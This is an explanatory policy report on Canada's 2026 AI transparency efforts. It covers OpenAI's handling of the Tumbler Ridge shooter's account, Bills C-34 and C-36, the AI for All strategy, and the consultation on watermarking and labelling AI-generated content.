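On 10 February 2026, eight days after ISED published the summary, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia. According to the authorities, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. The attack injured about 25 others.

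It soon emerged that OpenAI's systems, which scan ChatGPT accounts for misuse, had detected hers in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported on 21 February. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities about her conversations, which described gun violence. They decided that the activity did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat. The Wall Street Journal first reported that debate, and *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) set out the sequence of events.

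OpenAI disclosed on 26 February that she had evaded the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after the RCMP, the national police force, released her name (CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026)). OpenAI also said that it had since changed its policy and would have referred her messages to the police under the new version (the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026)).

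By then ministers had summoned OpenAI. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, met the company's head of policy and six colleagues that month and told them to make changes. If they did not act quickly, Fraser said, "the government's going to be making changes". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user to the authorities. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

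Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that month, and survivors filed 30 more at the start of September (The New York Times, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the company should have notified the police when it closed the account.

AIDA would probably not have helped, even if Parliament had passed it with the 2023 amendments. Its incident reports would have covered harmful systems and failed safeguards, but in June 2025 OpenAI's detection system had worked, and the danger came from a user. Eby's proposal deals with this directly by creating a duty to warn the police about an individual, but Parliament would have to decide how certain a company must be before it hands over private conversations. A lower threshold would send the police more conversations from people who pose no danger.

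The shooting also exposed a gap in what the public and governments knew about OpenAI. The company had made a decision about public safety in Canada in June 2025, and Canadians learned of it only after the attack. If companies had been required to report regularly how many accounts they ban for violent content, how many they refer to the police and by what criteria, officials could have questioned OpenAI's threshold before February, though the reports would not have identified Van Rootselaar.

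### What Parliament heard about disclosure

Twelve weeks after the shooting, on 5 May 2026, three ISED officials testified before the Senate transport and communications committee, which was studying AI. Asked whether Europe had gone too far, Samir Chhabra, a director general at ISED, said that Canada's approach was becoming "more akin to" the United Kingdom's, which deals with AI through separate rules for areas such as privacy, online harms and transport (Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026)). He did not rule out a general AI law to fill the gaps, but the legislation he discussed in most detail was PIPEDA reform. A senator asked his colleague for a date for that reform, but the chair moved on before anyone answered.

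The officials announced no new disclosure rules, although the senators gave them several opportunities to do so. Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne asked what protections already existed for children who form relationships with chatbots. Chhabra answered that many of the larger companies publish model cards, which describe a model and its safeguards, and that some now refer users in distress to mental health services. He saw opportunities to work with the industry on "how to better standardize or encourage these approaches". That would keep publication voluntary and leave parents dependent on the companies' own accounts of their safeguards, which Chhabra acknowledged may weaken over a long conversation. Researchers at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, were studying the problem with CAISI funding.

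Paula Simons asked whether anyone could warn consumers that AI search results are unreliable. Chhabra said that the tools had improved greatly and typically carry a disclaimer about mistakes, and that competition should push companies towards quality. He did not argue for a government-mandated warning. He described more government action on deepfakes, citing criminal and privacy law and a research agenda on AI-generated content that Canada had published with Australia. He and Miville-Dechêne both accepted that people increasingly cannot tell a fake from the real thing by looking. If so, public education alone will not be enough, and viewers will need some kind of label or detection tool.

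The most specific request came from artists and publishers, who want to know whether developers have trained AI on their work. Chhabra counted about 16 cases before Canadian courts, mostly from media publishers. He said creators generally wanted Parliament not to amend the Copyright Act while those cases proceed, but some also asked the government for more transparency about training, because they cannot enforce their rights over uses they do not know about. The European Union requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Chhabra warned that companies have struggled to write summaries detailed enough to be useful, and that it can be hard to identify every book or article used to train a model. These difficulties are reasons to write such a rule carefully, and perhaps to require less than a full list, but they do not answer the creators' complaint.

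At the House of Commons industry committee, a Bloc Québécois member asked Bengio whether Canada should copy Europe's legislation, given that Europe lags in AI development. Bengio called the supposed link between Europe's legislation and its lag "a myth" and blamed cautious investors. He asked for a law with only two elements, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Industry and Technology*. Companies would have to be open about how they manage risks when they build and deploy AI, and they would have to show through that process that their systems will not cause harms scientists can anticipate.

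The disclosure element is modest. Bengio said that Europe's code of practice mostly covers what companies were already doing, but makes their reports public and compulsory and lets a regulator step in if something goes wrong. He said all but one of the American companies had agreed to its terms. Showing that a system will not cause foreseeable harm is much harder, and a strict requirement to do so could keep products off the market.

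Bengio's testimony weakens Solomon's argument about Canada acting alone, at least for disclosure. California, New York and the European Union already have similar laws, he said, so Canada would be joining others. A company that writes a risk report for Brussels could send the same report to Ottawa at little extra cost. Since that report would already be public, the main benefit to Canada would be having its own regulator that could ask follow-up questions and act on the answers. That would require an institution as well as a disclosure rule.

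### AI for All

Carney launched the new strategy on 4 June 2026. It has six pillars: protecting Canadians and democracy, teaching people to use AI, spreading adoption through the economy, building Canadian computing and research capacity, helping Canadian AI companies grow, and working with allied countries. The government promised legislation, investments and programs over five years (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026).

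In the first pillar of ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Canada promises to "work on AI transparency", for example through watermarks on AI-generated content, to help people recognize when they are dealing with AI or its output. This wording is weaker than that of the commitments on either side of it, under which Canada "will introduce" online safety laws and "will create" a certification program. The government could keep the transparency promise with research, guidance or a statute. Watermarking is the only method mentioned, and it would not help someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected.

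The paragraph introducing the commitment covers more than the commitment itself. In it, ISED lists identifying AI-generated content, knowing when one is using an AI system, and monitoring and reporting on AI incidents and how systems operate. It also mentions the growing use of AI agents. Most of what the department would ask about in July was therefore already in the strategy as background.

Three other commitments would give people information about AI without necessarily requiring companies to disclose anything. CAISI will get $50 million to track new risks, expand its technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models. Independent tests could be more reliable than a company's own model card, but ISED did not say whether the institute will publish all its results or whether companies must give it access to unreleased models.

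The Canada Trusted AI Certification program is meant to help people identify trustworthy AI products. It responds to a request from the consultation, and consumers can use a mark on a product more easily than a technical report. But the mark's value depends on what a product must do to earn it, who checks, and whether it lapses when the developer updates the model, and ISED had not settled any of these in the strategy. If certification is voluntary, the least trustworthy products may go without it. The government will also renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI program, which could supply the tests that certifiers use.

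Transparency also has to compete for attention with much larger and more precise goals, as the wording of the commitments shows.

| Commitment in AI for All | Money stated | Target stated |
|---|---|---|
| AI transparency, including watermarking | None | None |
| CAISI | $50 million | None |
| Trusted AI Certification | None | None |
| Standards Council's AI program | Renewed, with no amount | None |
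| Business adoption | $500 million for regional programs; $500 million in financing for smaller firms | 60% of businesses by 2034 |
| Public supercomputer | None | Built by 2031 |
| Large Canadian data centres | Tens of billions in investment, at full scale | 850 megawatts by 2030, as proposed by partners |
| First "AI mission", in health care | $200 million | Better health outcomes |

The government also wants AI to add nearly $200 billion to GDP and help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. Statistics Canada publishes the adoption figure, so a minister who misses the adoption target will have to explain why. There is no comparable measure of progress for "working on" transparency.

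ISED says the goals support each other because people will not use AI they do not trust. It cites an international study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI, and calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on deeper use. The evidence for this is mixed, at least for businesses. The strategy uses a baseline adoption rate of about 12%, but ISED reports that the rate had reached 19.2% by the second quarter of 2026, triple the 2024 level. Canada needs to gain about five percentage points a year to reach the target of 60% by 2034, so at its recent pace of seven points a year, it could get there without new disclosure rules.

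According to figures in the strategy, 78% of firms that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services, so distrust is not the main reason companies give for holding back, either. Watermarks will not change their minds. The better argument for transparency is that it protects people who deal with AI whether they trust it or not, such as job applicants and the targets of voice-cloning scams. That argument holds even if adoption rises sharply. Sébastien Lauzier, one of the ISED officials at the Senate hearing, had made a related point a month before the launch: "A high adoption rate of AI by itself is not necessarily a success."

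The first reactions focused on what the strategy lacked. The Canadian Press described it as "light on timelines and details" in CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026). CFJC Today also reported that opposition MPs said it did not go far enough to address people's concerns. Lawyers noticed that it included no successor to AIDA. National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* observed that the government had promised to reform existing areas of law but had not promised a new statute on AI itself. On watermarking, Mondaq's *AI for All* pointed out that ISED had not explained how a requirement would apply to AI companies outside Canada, or whether Canadian businesses might have to label content when their foreign competitors did not.

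Parliament had passed two of the narrower laws by the time the transparency consultation opened in July. The Protecting Victims Act (Bill C-16), which the government introduced in December 2025, targets people who distribute sexual deepfakes without consent. The Strong and Free Elections Act (Bill C-25) deals with AI-enabled misinformation during elections. The June bills on online safety and privacy, C-34 and C-36, would place new duties on companies that run chatbots or use personal information in AI systems.

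## June 2026: what the online safety and privacy bills would make companies disclose

The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026 and Bill C-36 on 15 June, less than two weeks after it launched AI for All. C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, deals with harmful content on social media and with chatbots that people can form relationships with. C-36 would replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Neither is a general AI law, as AIDA would have been, but both would make companies disclose information about AI. These requirements would apply mostly to companies that run a service or make decisions about people, not to those that build the underlying models.

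Bill C-34 succeeds Bill C-63, and Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, is responsible for it. In March 2026, the month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the government reconvened its expert group on online safety to advise on newer problems, including AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

### Which services Bill C-34 would cover

Under Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a social media service is a website or app whose main purpose is to let users communicate across provincial or national borders by sharing content. The definition of a chatbot service is longer. It covers an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

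- it works over the internet, through a website or app open to the public in Canada;
- it converses in ordinary language and gives adaptive, human-like responses;
- people could use it, over several sessions, to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship, romance or therapy;
- its developer or operator has not fully scripted its responses.

The condition about relationships depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for. ChatGPT would very probably meet it. A bank's customer service chatbot is harder to classify, because one built on a general language model may be able to chat about anything. Cabinet could settle such cases by exempting systems that exclusively serve a purpose listed in regulations.

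The duties would apply only to services with more users than a threshold cabinet would set by regulation, or exactly that many, and to smaller services that cabinet designates individually. To designate a small chatbot, cabinet must be satisfied that it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. The bill contains no user numbers, and Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the precise scope won't be known until draft regulations circulate. Critics made the same complaint about AIDA's "high-impact" systems. C-34 is clearer than the 2022 bill because a company can at least tell whether it runs a kind of service the bill covers. But a new companion app could attract many lonely teenagers before it reached the threshold or cabinet designated it.

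Cabinet could later add other kinds of websites and apps if the new regulator found that they posed a significant risk to children. An AI image generator might fall into this group. Its operator would then have to build in child-protection features and report on them, but would not have to label the images.

### What chatbot operators would have to do

Under C-34's "duty to act responsibly", operators of regulated chatbots must reduce the risk that the chatbot will produce any of seven kinds of harmful content, such as content that incites violence or encourages a child to self-harm. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. Operators must also publish guidelines describing their safeguards, give users a way to flag failures,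 and provide a contact person for complaints.

Operators must also take adequate measures against several kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour. One is posing as a human in a way likely to mislead a user, or otherwise being deceptive about being AI. Another is posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice, based on that deception, that a user could reasonably rely on. This rule does not cover a chatbot that gives poor legal advice without pretending to be a lawyer. A third is using manipulative techniques that encourage emotional attachment in a way that may lead users to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality.

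None of this creates a duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as the 2023 AIDA amendments would have. C-34 requires measures against deception, but an operator might argue that a chatbot deceives no one if it never claims to be human and says it is AI when asked. That argument would be weaker for a chatbot with a human name, a photograph and a life story. The regulator could remove the doubt by making regulations that require a notice.

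The rule also protects only "a user of the service". If someone tells an AI agent to email a landlord, the rule does not protect the landlord, who is not a user of the chatbot, even if the email reads as though a person wrote it.

The bill lists what the regulator must consider when deciding whether a social media platform's safeguards are adequate, including the platform's size and its technical and financial capacity. It has no such list for chatbots, so a small chatbot company that cabinet designates might have to meet the same standard as OpenAI. The regulator would, however, have to consider the company's ability to pay when setting a penalty.

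### Safety plans and referrals to the police

The broadest disclosure duty in C-34 is the digital safety plan, which operators must submit to the regulator for each regulated service and publish on that service. In its plan, a chatbot operator must describe the risks it has found, its measures against them, how well it thinks those measures work and the indicators it uses to judge. It must also give figures on what users flagged and how it responded, state the resources it devotes to safety, and summarize any research it has done or commissioned on harmful behaviour or risky design features.

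The requirement to summarize research could be especially useful, because a company that studied whether its chatbot made users more isolated could no longer keep the findings entirely from the regulator. The company could still leave trade secrets and confidential commercial or technical information out of the public version of its plan, and would initially decide what counts as confidential, but the regulator would see the full plan. The regulator could also accredit research organizations to see an inventory of the data behind the plans, and then order a company to give named researchers access to particular data.

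The plans also address the gap in police notification that Tumbler Ridge exposed. Operators would have to report what criteria they use, if any, to decide whether to notify the police about content suggesting that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. They would also have to report how many notifications they made, to which agencies, and in what circumstances. The public version of the report would leave out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation.

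Officials could have read and questioned OpenAI's criterion of an imminent threat, but they would not necessarily have learned how many cases the company considered but did not refer. The plan includes the number of referrals, and a low number could mean either that few users were dangerous or that the company's threshold was too high.

Referral would remain voluntary. The regulator must consult the RCMP and then issue guidelines on when operators "should" notify the force. These would set the national threshold David Eby had asked for, but an operator that ignored them would not break the act. The minister must begin a review of the act within three years of the review clause taking effect, and the review's report must recommend whether to make notification mandatory.

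### Labels on synthetic content

C-34 also requires social media platforms to label synthetic content. The bill defines this as an image, video or audio recording made by electronic or mechanical means, including with AI, that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording. A realistic fake video of a politician taking a bribe would count, whether made with AI or ordinary editing software. A cartoon would not, and the definition excludes text, such as a fake news article.

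Platforms would have to label only content that meets further criteria in regulations, which the regulator has yet to write, and only as far as is reasonable for them. In judging their efforts, the regulator must consider how much synthetic content they label correctly, how often they wrongly label authentic content, what is technically feasible, and the platform's size and means. False labels matter because a politician caught in a real recording would benefit if the platform marked it as synthetic. *Everything at Once*, a commentary on the bill, called the labelling duty useful for transparency.

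Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to create a realistic image of a flooded Toronto subway station and posts it on Instagram. Instagram would have to label the image if it met the bill's criteria and Instagram could reasonably identify it. OpenAI would not have to label it, even if ChatGPT were a regulated chatbot, because the bill places this duty only on social media services.

The reason is the bill's general approach. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that harmful content spreads through algorithms that amplify and recommend it, and that the services that design those systems should be responsible for the risks. On this view, the fake subway picture becomes a public problem when Instagram shows it to thousands of people. There is also a practical case for regulating platforms, because they carry images from every tool, including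 free models that anyone can run at home and whose makers Canada could not easily reach.

The weakness is that a platform often cannot tell where an image came from. An AI company could attach a watermark or a record of origin when its system generates the image, which a platform such as Instagram could then read, but C-34 does not require this. The AIDA amendments, by contrast, bound the companies releasing AI systems but not the platforms. A workable system probably needs to place duties on both.

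The labelling rule also leaves out private messaging features, so a parent who received a fake kidnapping message in their child's cloned voice through a platform's private chat would see no label. Platforms would generally have to make a sexual deepfake inaccessible in Canada within 24 hours of identifying it or of a user flagging it. They could dismiss a flag they considered frivolous, and the bill gives the user who flagged the image no right to have the platform reconsider. That user could still complain to the regulator after making their best efforts to resolve the matter with the platform.

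### The Digital Safety Commission

C-34 would create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada to enforce these requirements. Cabinet would appoint three to five full-time members for renewable terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause. That would make the Commission considerably more independent than AIDA's commissioner would have been.

The Commission could summon witnesses, hold hearings, demand documents and order a company to comply. Its inspectors could enter premises, including by remote access to computer systems, with a warrant or the occupant's consent. The Commission could also write many of the detailed rules after publishing drafts for comment, but cabinet would control the user thresholds.

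The maximum penalty for a violation would be $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater. Each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. For offences such as disobeying an order or lying to the Commission, a court could impose a fine of up to $20 million or 5% of revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million for a violation and $500 million for an offence. A company could defend itself by showing due diligence.

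C-36 would change the Commission proposed in C-34 before it began work. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) explains that the privacy bill would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and add private-sector privacy to its mandate. One member would serve as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. As drafted, C-36 therefore depends on C-34 for its regulator. If C-34 stalled, the government would have to amend C-36 or find another body to enforce it. Bill C-27 had a similar problem because it combined AI rules with privacy reform, and using separate bills has only partly solved it.

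### What C-36 would tell people about automated decisions

C-36 defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a company could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve the software's recommendations. The rules apply only if the system's prediction, recommendation or decision could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on the person. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that this threshold differs from the one in Bill C-27. The bill does not define the phrase, but it probably covers refusing a mortgage and not recommending a film.

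Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) would require a bank that uses software to reject loan applications, for example, to publish a general account of how it uses such systems, so applicants could find out beforehand that software plays a part. The bank would not have to tell an applicant at the time of a refusal that software had produced it.

To learn more, the applicant would have to write to the bank, which would have 30 days to reply, or up to 60 if it needed more time and gave notice. The bank would have to explain in plain language what types of personal information the system had used, where the information came from, and the reasons or main factors behind the result. It might answer that, according to a credit bureau, the applicant's debts were too high for their income. The applicant could then send written arguments to an employee able to review the result, but the bill does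 not require the bank to change it or to reply with reasons.

The explanation would help someone correct a mistake, such as a repaid debt still listed as unpaid, but it would do much less to reveal discrimination. C-36 gives individuals a right to ask only about their own result, so an applicant would not learn how often the system rejected people from different groups, how the bank had tested it or how accurate it was.

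A bank that bought its scoring model would also need its supplier's help. C-36 places the duty to explain on the organization that controls the personal information, and exempts service providers from most of the act when they process information on its behalf. The bank would have to negotiate a contractual right to an explanation of the model, which a small lender might struggle to get from a large AI company.

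Like the privacy part of C-27, C-36 covers employees and job applicants only at federally regulated employers, so someone rejected by a retailer's hiring tool would have no federal right to an explanation. Cabinet could also exempt companies from C-36 for information they handle within a province that has a substantially similar privacy law.

The right to an explanation also has weaker enforcement than much of the bill. If the bank refused or did not answer, the applicant could complain to the new commissioner within six months. The commissioner could investigate and propose an order, and the Commission could make the bank comply. In some circumstances, the applicant could also sue for losses. But C-36 does not include the section containing this right in its list of provisions whose breach can lead to an administrative penalty. The list does include the section requiring companies to publish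 information about their practices, so a bank that published nothing about its automated systems could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue.

Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) reports that the bill would also allow fines, separate from these penalties, of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue. C-36 caps the total penalty for all contraventions found in a single investigation, whereas C-34 counts each violation, and each day it continues, separately.

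C-36 could also make AI training a little more transparent. It would let companies use personal information without consent for an activity in which they have a "legitimate interest", if that interest outweighs the foreseeable harm and a reasonable person would expect the use. A company that relied on this exception, for example to train an AI model on its customers' information, would have to publish a description of the activity but would not have to list the data. The description would be of little use to authors and publishers trying to find out whether a developer had copied their books.

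### Deletion and surveillance pricing

C-36 would let people ask a company in writing to dispose of their personal information. The company would have to do so if it had handled the information illegally, if the person had withdrawn consent, or if it no longer needed the information to provide something the person had requested. Unless it had broken the act, the company could refuse if deletion would harm it unduly and that harm outweighed the effect that keeping the information would have on the person. It would have to give the person reasons and report such a refusal to the Commission. The company could anonymize the information instead of deleting it.

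When he introduced the bill, Solomon told reporters that this right would extend to deepfakes, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). The deletion clause does not mention deepfakes. A fake image of an identifiable person may well count as personal information, but the victim would have to show that the company controlled the image and that one of the three grounds applied. The clause sets no deadline beyond "as soon as feasible". For a sexual deepfake on a large platform, the 24-hour rule in C-34 would probably be quicker and easier to use.

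Solomon also said that C-36 would give the government a path towards dealing with surveillance pricing, in which a company uses someone's personal data to decide what to charge them. A travel site might, for example, raise the fare for a customer whose browsing suggested an urgent trip. DLA Piper found the phrase "inappropriate surveillance pricing" in the government's background document. The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data*, crediting BetaKit, noted that the bill itself does not name the practice.

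C-36 offers a general rule that companies may use personal information only in ways that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even with consent. Factors include how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a legitimate business need and whether it could meet that need less intrusively. The regulator could find that the travel site's pricing failed this test, which could lead to penalties. But the site would not know in advance which pricing practices would fail. A loyalty discount, for example, also uses personal data to set a price, but most customers would probably find it acceptable. The Next Web reported that Solomon plans to ask the new regulator for guidance once it is operating.

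The rules on automated decisions may not help the traveller much, because an extra $40 on a fare is unlikely to count as a significant effect, so the site might not have to explain it. C-36 could eventually stop some surveillance pricing without requiring companies to tell customers when it happens to them.

### Deepfakes, elections and cyber incidents

By July, Parliament had passed two narrower laws, on sexual deepfakes (C-16) and election deception (C-25). Neither created a general duty to tell people that content is AI-generated. C-16 became law between 10 June, when C-34's text still treated its royal assent as uncertain, and 23 July, when the consultation began. It punishes people who distribute sexual deepfakes, and labelling the content as AI-generated would not excuse them, since the harm to the person shown does not depend on fooling anyone.

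Bill C-8 requires operators of critical cyber systems, the computer systems behind services such as telecommunications and banking, to report cybersecurity incidents to the Communications Security Establishment, the federal cyber intelligence agency. A bank would have to report an attack in which hackers used AI to break into its payment system, but C-8 would not require a report if the bank's own AI system wrongly froze thousands of accounts without a security breach. C-36 has a similar limit, because its duty to report breaches applies only to lost, stolen or improperly disclosed personal information.

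### When the duties could take effect

Parliament of Canada records showed C-34 still at second reading in the House on 24 August 2026 and C-36 at the same stage the next day. Even after royal assent, both would need cabinet orders to come into force.

Guidance on surveillance pricing is unlikely before 2028. Parliament must pass C-36, and also C-34 if the regulator is to take its planned form. Cabinet must then bring the relevant parts into force and appoint members, who will need staff. Solomon can make his request only after that, and the bill requires the Commission to consult stakeholders when it develops guidance. If Parliament passed both bills by the summer of 2027, and the appointments and consultation each took about six months, the guidance would appear in mid-2028.

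That schedule is fairly optimistic. C-27, introduced at almost the same point in June 2022, took ten months to finish second reading and never left committee. The schedule also leads only to guidance, which would explain how the regulator interprets the general rule but would not bind companies. An investigation of a particular company, with a review by the Commission and an appeal to the Federal Court, would take longer. But the general rule on appropriate purposes would apply as soon as it came into force, and the commissioner could investigate a blatant case without waiting for guidance.

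Michael Geist expects better transparency about automated decisions in 2030 at the earliest, which is part of his case for a separate AI transparency act. That date is plausible, since ISED expected to need at least two years after royal assent to bring AIDA into force. If Parliament passed C-36 at the end of 2027 and the government took two years to bring it into force, the right to an explanation would begin around the end of 2029. The first rejected borrowers would then have to request explanations, wait a month or two and complain about any refusals, so the regulator's first decisions would come in 2030 or later.

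Geist's date is a reasonable forecast of how slowly Parliament and the government will work, but the bill doesn't require them to take that long. Unlike AIDA, C-36 itself specifies what an explanation must contain, who can ask for it and how long a company has to answer, so cabinet would not need to finish a large set of regulations first. Once the Commission was running, ministers could in principle bring these sections into force in 2028.

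C-34 needs more preparation. Cabinet must set the user thresholds that determine which large services the act covers, and the Commission must publish a draft and take comments before defining which synthetic content needs a label. The chatbot duties depend less on regulations, so they could start earlier than the labels.

### How much the bills would cover

On the day he introduced C-36, Solomon said, "This is how we build trust in new technologies, including AI" (Government of Canada, 2026). He presented the bill as a way to make companies accountable for how they handle data. Together, the two bills would provide for an independent regulator, large penalties and, for the biggest chatbots, regular reports on risks and safeguards.

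For people concerned about the most powerful AI models, C-34 is at most a first step. A digital safety plan comes close to the risk-management disclosure that Yoshua Bengio had asked MPs to require, but only for chatbots and only for the harms in C-34. A company could file a complete plan without mentioning whether its model can help someone break into a power grid. A developer that sold its model to other businesses and ran no public chatbot might not file a plan.

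The bills would leave disclosure divided as follows. The rows marked "Nobody" are those for which no bill creates a general duty.

| Information | Who would disclose it | To whom | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a realistic image, video or recording is synthetic | Regulated social media platforms | Users | C-34 |
| That a chatbot is AI | Operators of regulated chatbots must prevent deception, with no express duty to post a notice | Users | C-34 |
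| Risks, safeguards and police referrals | Operators of regulated social media and chatbots | The Commission, with an edited version for the public | C-34 |
| Data behind the safety plans | The same operators, if the Commission orders it | Accredited researchers | C-34 |
| General use of automated decision systems | Companies covered by C-36 | The public | C-36 |
| Reasons for a particular automated result | Companies covered by C-36 | The person affected, on written request | C-36 |
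| Cybersecurity incidents | Operators of critical cyber systems | Communications Security Establishment | C-8 |
| A watermark or other mark added when AI generates content | Nobody | | None |
| That a text is AI-generated | Nobody | | None |
| An AI model's capabilities, test results and training data | Nobody | | None |
| Serious AI failures that involve no security or data breach, soon after they happen | Nobody | | None |
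| That an AI agent is dealing with an outsider for its user | Nobody | | None |

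## July 2026: the consultation's questions on AI-generated content and chatbots

The transparency consultation that ISED opened on 23 July 2026 covers five areas: AI-generated content, chatbots, information about AI systems, serious incidents and AI agents. Bills C-34 and C-36 would leave many AI-generated images and texts unlabelled and would not stop many chatbots from passing as human. ISED asked whether Canada needs more than the two bills, and which companies should be responsible.

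### The design of the consultation

For each area in the discussion paper, ISED describes the problem, what companies already do about it, and the laws in Canada and abroad, and then asks four questions. Four more questions at the end apply to every area. Many of the 24 questions combine two or three separate ones.

In every area, ISED asks which organisations should provide the information, whether current practice and law are good enough, and what the government should do if they are not, with examples ranging from regulation to public education. In every area except incidents, it also asks when the information matters most.

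The Logic noted at the launch that Ottawa was not yet suggesting any specific measures, so a respondent could argue for a new statute, a school program or no action. But without a draft rule, a company could not tell whether the rule would cover its product or what compliance would cost. Some questions were also too general to help much with drafting one. For example, ISED asked people whether being able to tell AI-generated content from human work would help them trust what they see online. Most would presumably say yes, but that would not settle who should have to label which content.

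The four cross-cutting questions are more useful for writing a law. ISED asked where transparency matters most and where action would be premature, how to treat small and medium-sized businesses, how to align federal measures with provincial, territorial and foreign ones, and how to keep up with the technology. The answers may conflict. For example, copying European rules would spare Canadian exporters a second set of requirements, but small firms that sell only in Canada would have to follow rules written for a much larger market.

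According to its consultation page, ISED treated submissions as public documents that it might post online, and told people to leave out confidential information. Outsiders can check the department's summary against any submissions it posts, but a company had little reason to describe problems such as how often its own labels fail.

### How companies mark AI-generated content

A hidden watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An image generator, for example, alters some pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and a tool designed to detect the pattern can find it. Google's SynthID can watermark images, audio, video and text. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive copying, though heavy editing may destroy it. A detector generally finds only the watermarks it was designed to detect, so if Google's tool finds none in a photograph, the photograph may be real or may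 come from another company's generator.

Provenance metadata is a record stored in the file, separately from the picture or sound. It can show where the content came from, what edits people made and whether they used AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include major technology companies, has written a specification for attaching this record securely. Metadata can hold much more detail than a watermark but is easier to lose. A screenshot, for instance, creates a new file without the original record.

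Metadata also raises a privacy problem, because a record of where a picture came from could expose the person who made it, such as someone posting evidence of police violence. The European Commission addresses this in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding explanation of the EU's new transparency rules. The Commission says that marks should show how content was made, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

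People can see a visible label without a detection tool. YouTube and Meta ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated and add a notice if they say yes, but scammers have a strong incentive to say no. Meta also labels content when its own systems detect AI. It initially flagged photographs that people had only retouched, and it changed how it applied the label after critics said the label was too broad to mean anything.

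Text is the hardest to watermark because readers can see every word, whereas an image can hide a signal among millions of pixels. In one simple method, a secret rule selects half of the vocabulary at each point in the text, and the model is more likely to choose those words when several would fit. A detector that knows the rule counts the favoured words. A 200-word passage written by a human should contain about 100. If the detector finds 140, the text almost certainly has a watermark, since chance would produce that many in fewer than one in ten million passages.

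But if a student rewrites half of that text, the detector should find about 120 favoured words, and about one in 350 human-written passages would reach that number. A university that receives thousands of essays could not safely accuse anyone on that basis. Short texts are even harder to classify. A 20-word product review with the same watermark would contain about 14 favoured words, and about one in 17 human-written reviews of that length would contain at least that many.

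ISED calls text watermarks brittle and easy to remove, and says many experts do not consider them ready for reliable use. If any requirement in this area would be premature, it is probably one to watermark text. A government could still require newspapers to print a notice above AI-written articles, since that does not depend on detection, but it would struggle to catch newspapers that left the notice out.

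Deliberate fraud is a problem for every method. Scammers can choose a generator that adds no watermark, or try to remove the one it adds. In 2023 an Ottawa couple lost a significant sum after following investment advice in a deepfake video of a well-known person. In a KPMG survey that ISED cites, nearly three-quarters of large Canadian businesses said AI-powered fraud had cost them between 1% and 5% of their annual profits in the preceding year. Two of the most common attacks were deepfake documents and phone calls imitating company executives. An employee who took such a call would see no label, even if the voice-cloning software had added a watermark.

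Labels should work better when the people involved are honest. During an evacuation, a resident may share a striking wildfire picture without knowing it is fake, and a label could stop them. But ISED warns that people may ignore labels they see everywhere, or assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. That assumption would become more tempting as honest companies labelled more of their content, even though the AI-generated content left unlabelled would more often be fraudulent. ISED says there is still little evidence on whether the recent foreign rules have helped the public identify AI-generated content.

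### What counts as AI-generated

Before requiring labels, the government has to decide how much AI involvement calls for one. ISED gives four examples on which reasonable people may disagree: a phone photo processed by the phone's AI, an article that a journalist has substantially rewritten from an AI draft, a real photograph that a designer has altered with AI tools, and a song with human vocals over an AI backing track. ISED also says a rule could aim broadly to inform people whenever AI played a part, or narrowly to help them identify only AI content that misrepresents reality.

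Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to add a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, to a wide range of output. It also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to add a visible or audible label to a narrower range, mainly deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest.

| Example | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Article 50 |
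|---|---|---|---|
| Phone photo with AI processing | Label | No label, unless the phone changes what the scene shows | No mark for routine corrections |
| Article rewritten from an AI draft | Label | No label if it is accurate | Mark on the AI draft; no visible label on the article after proper editorial review |
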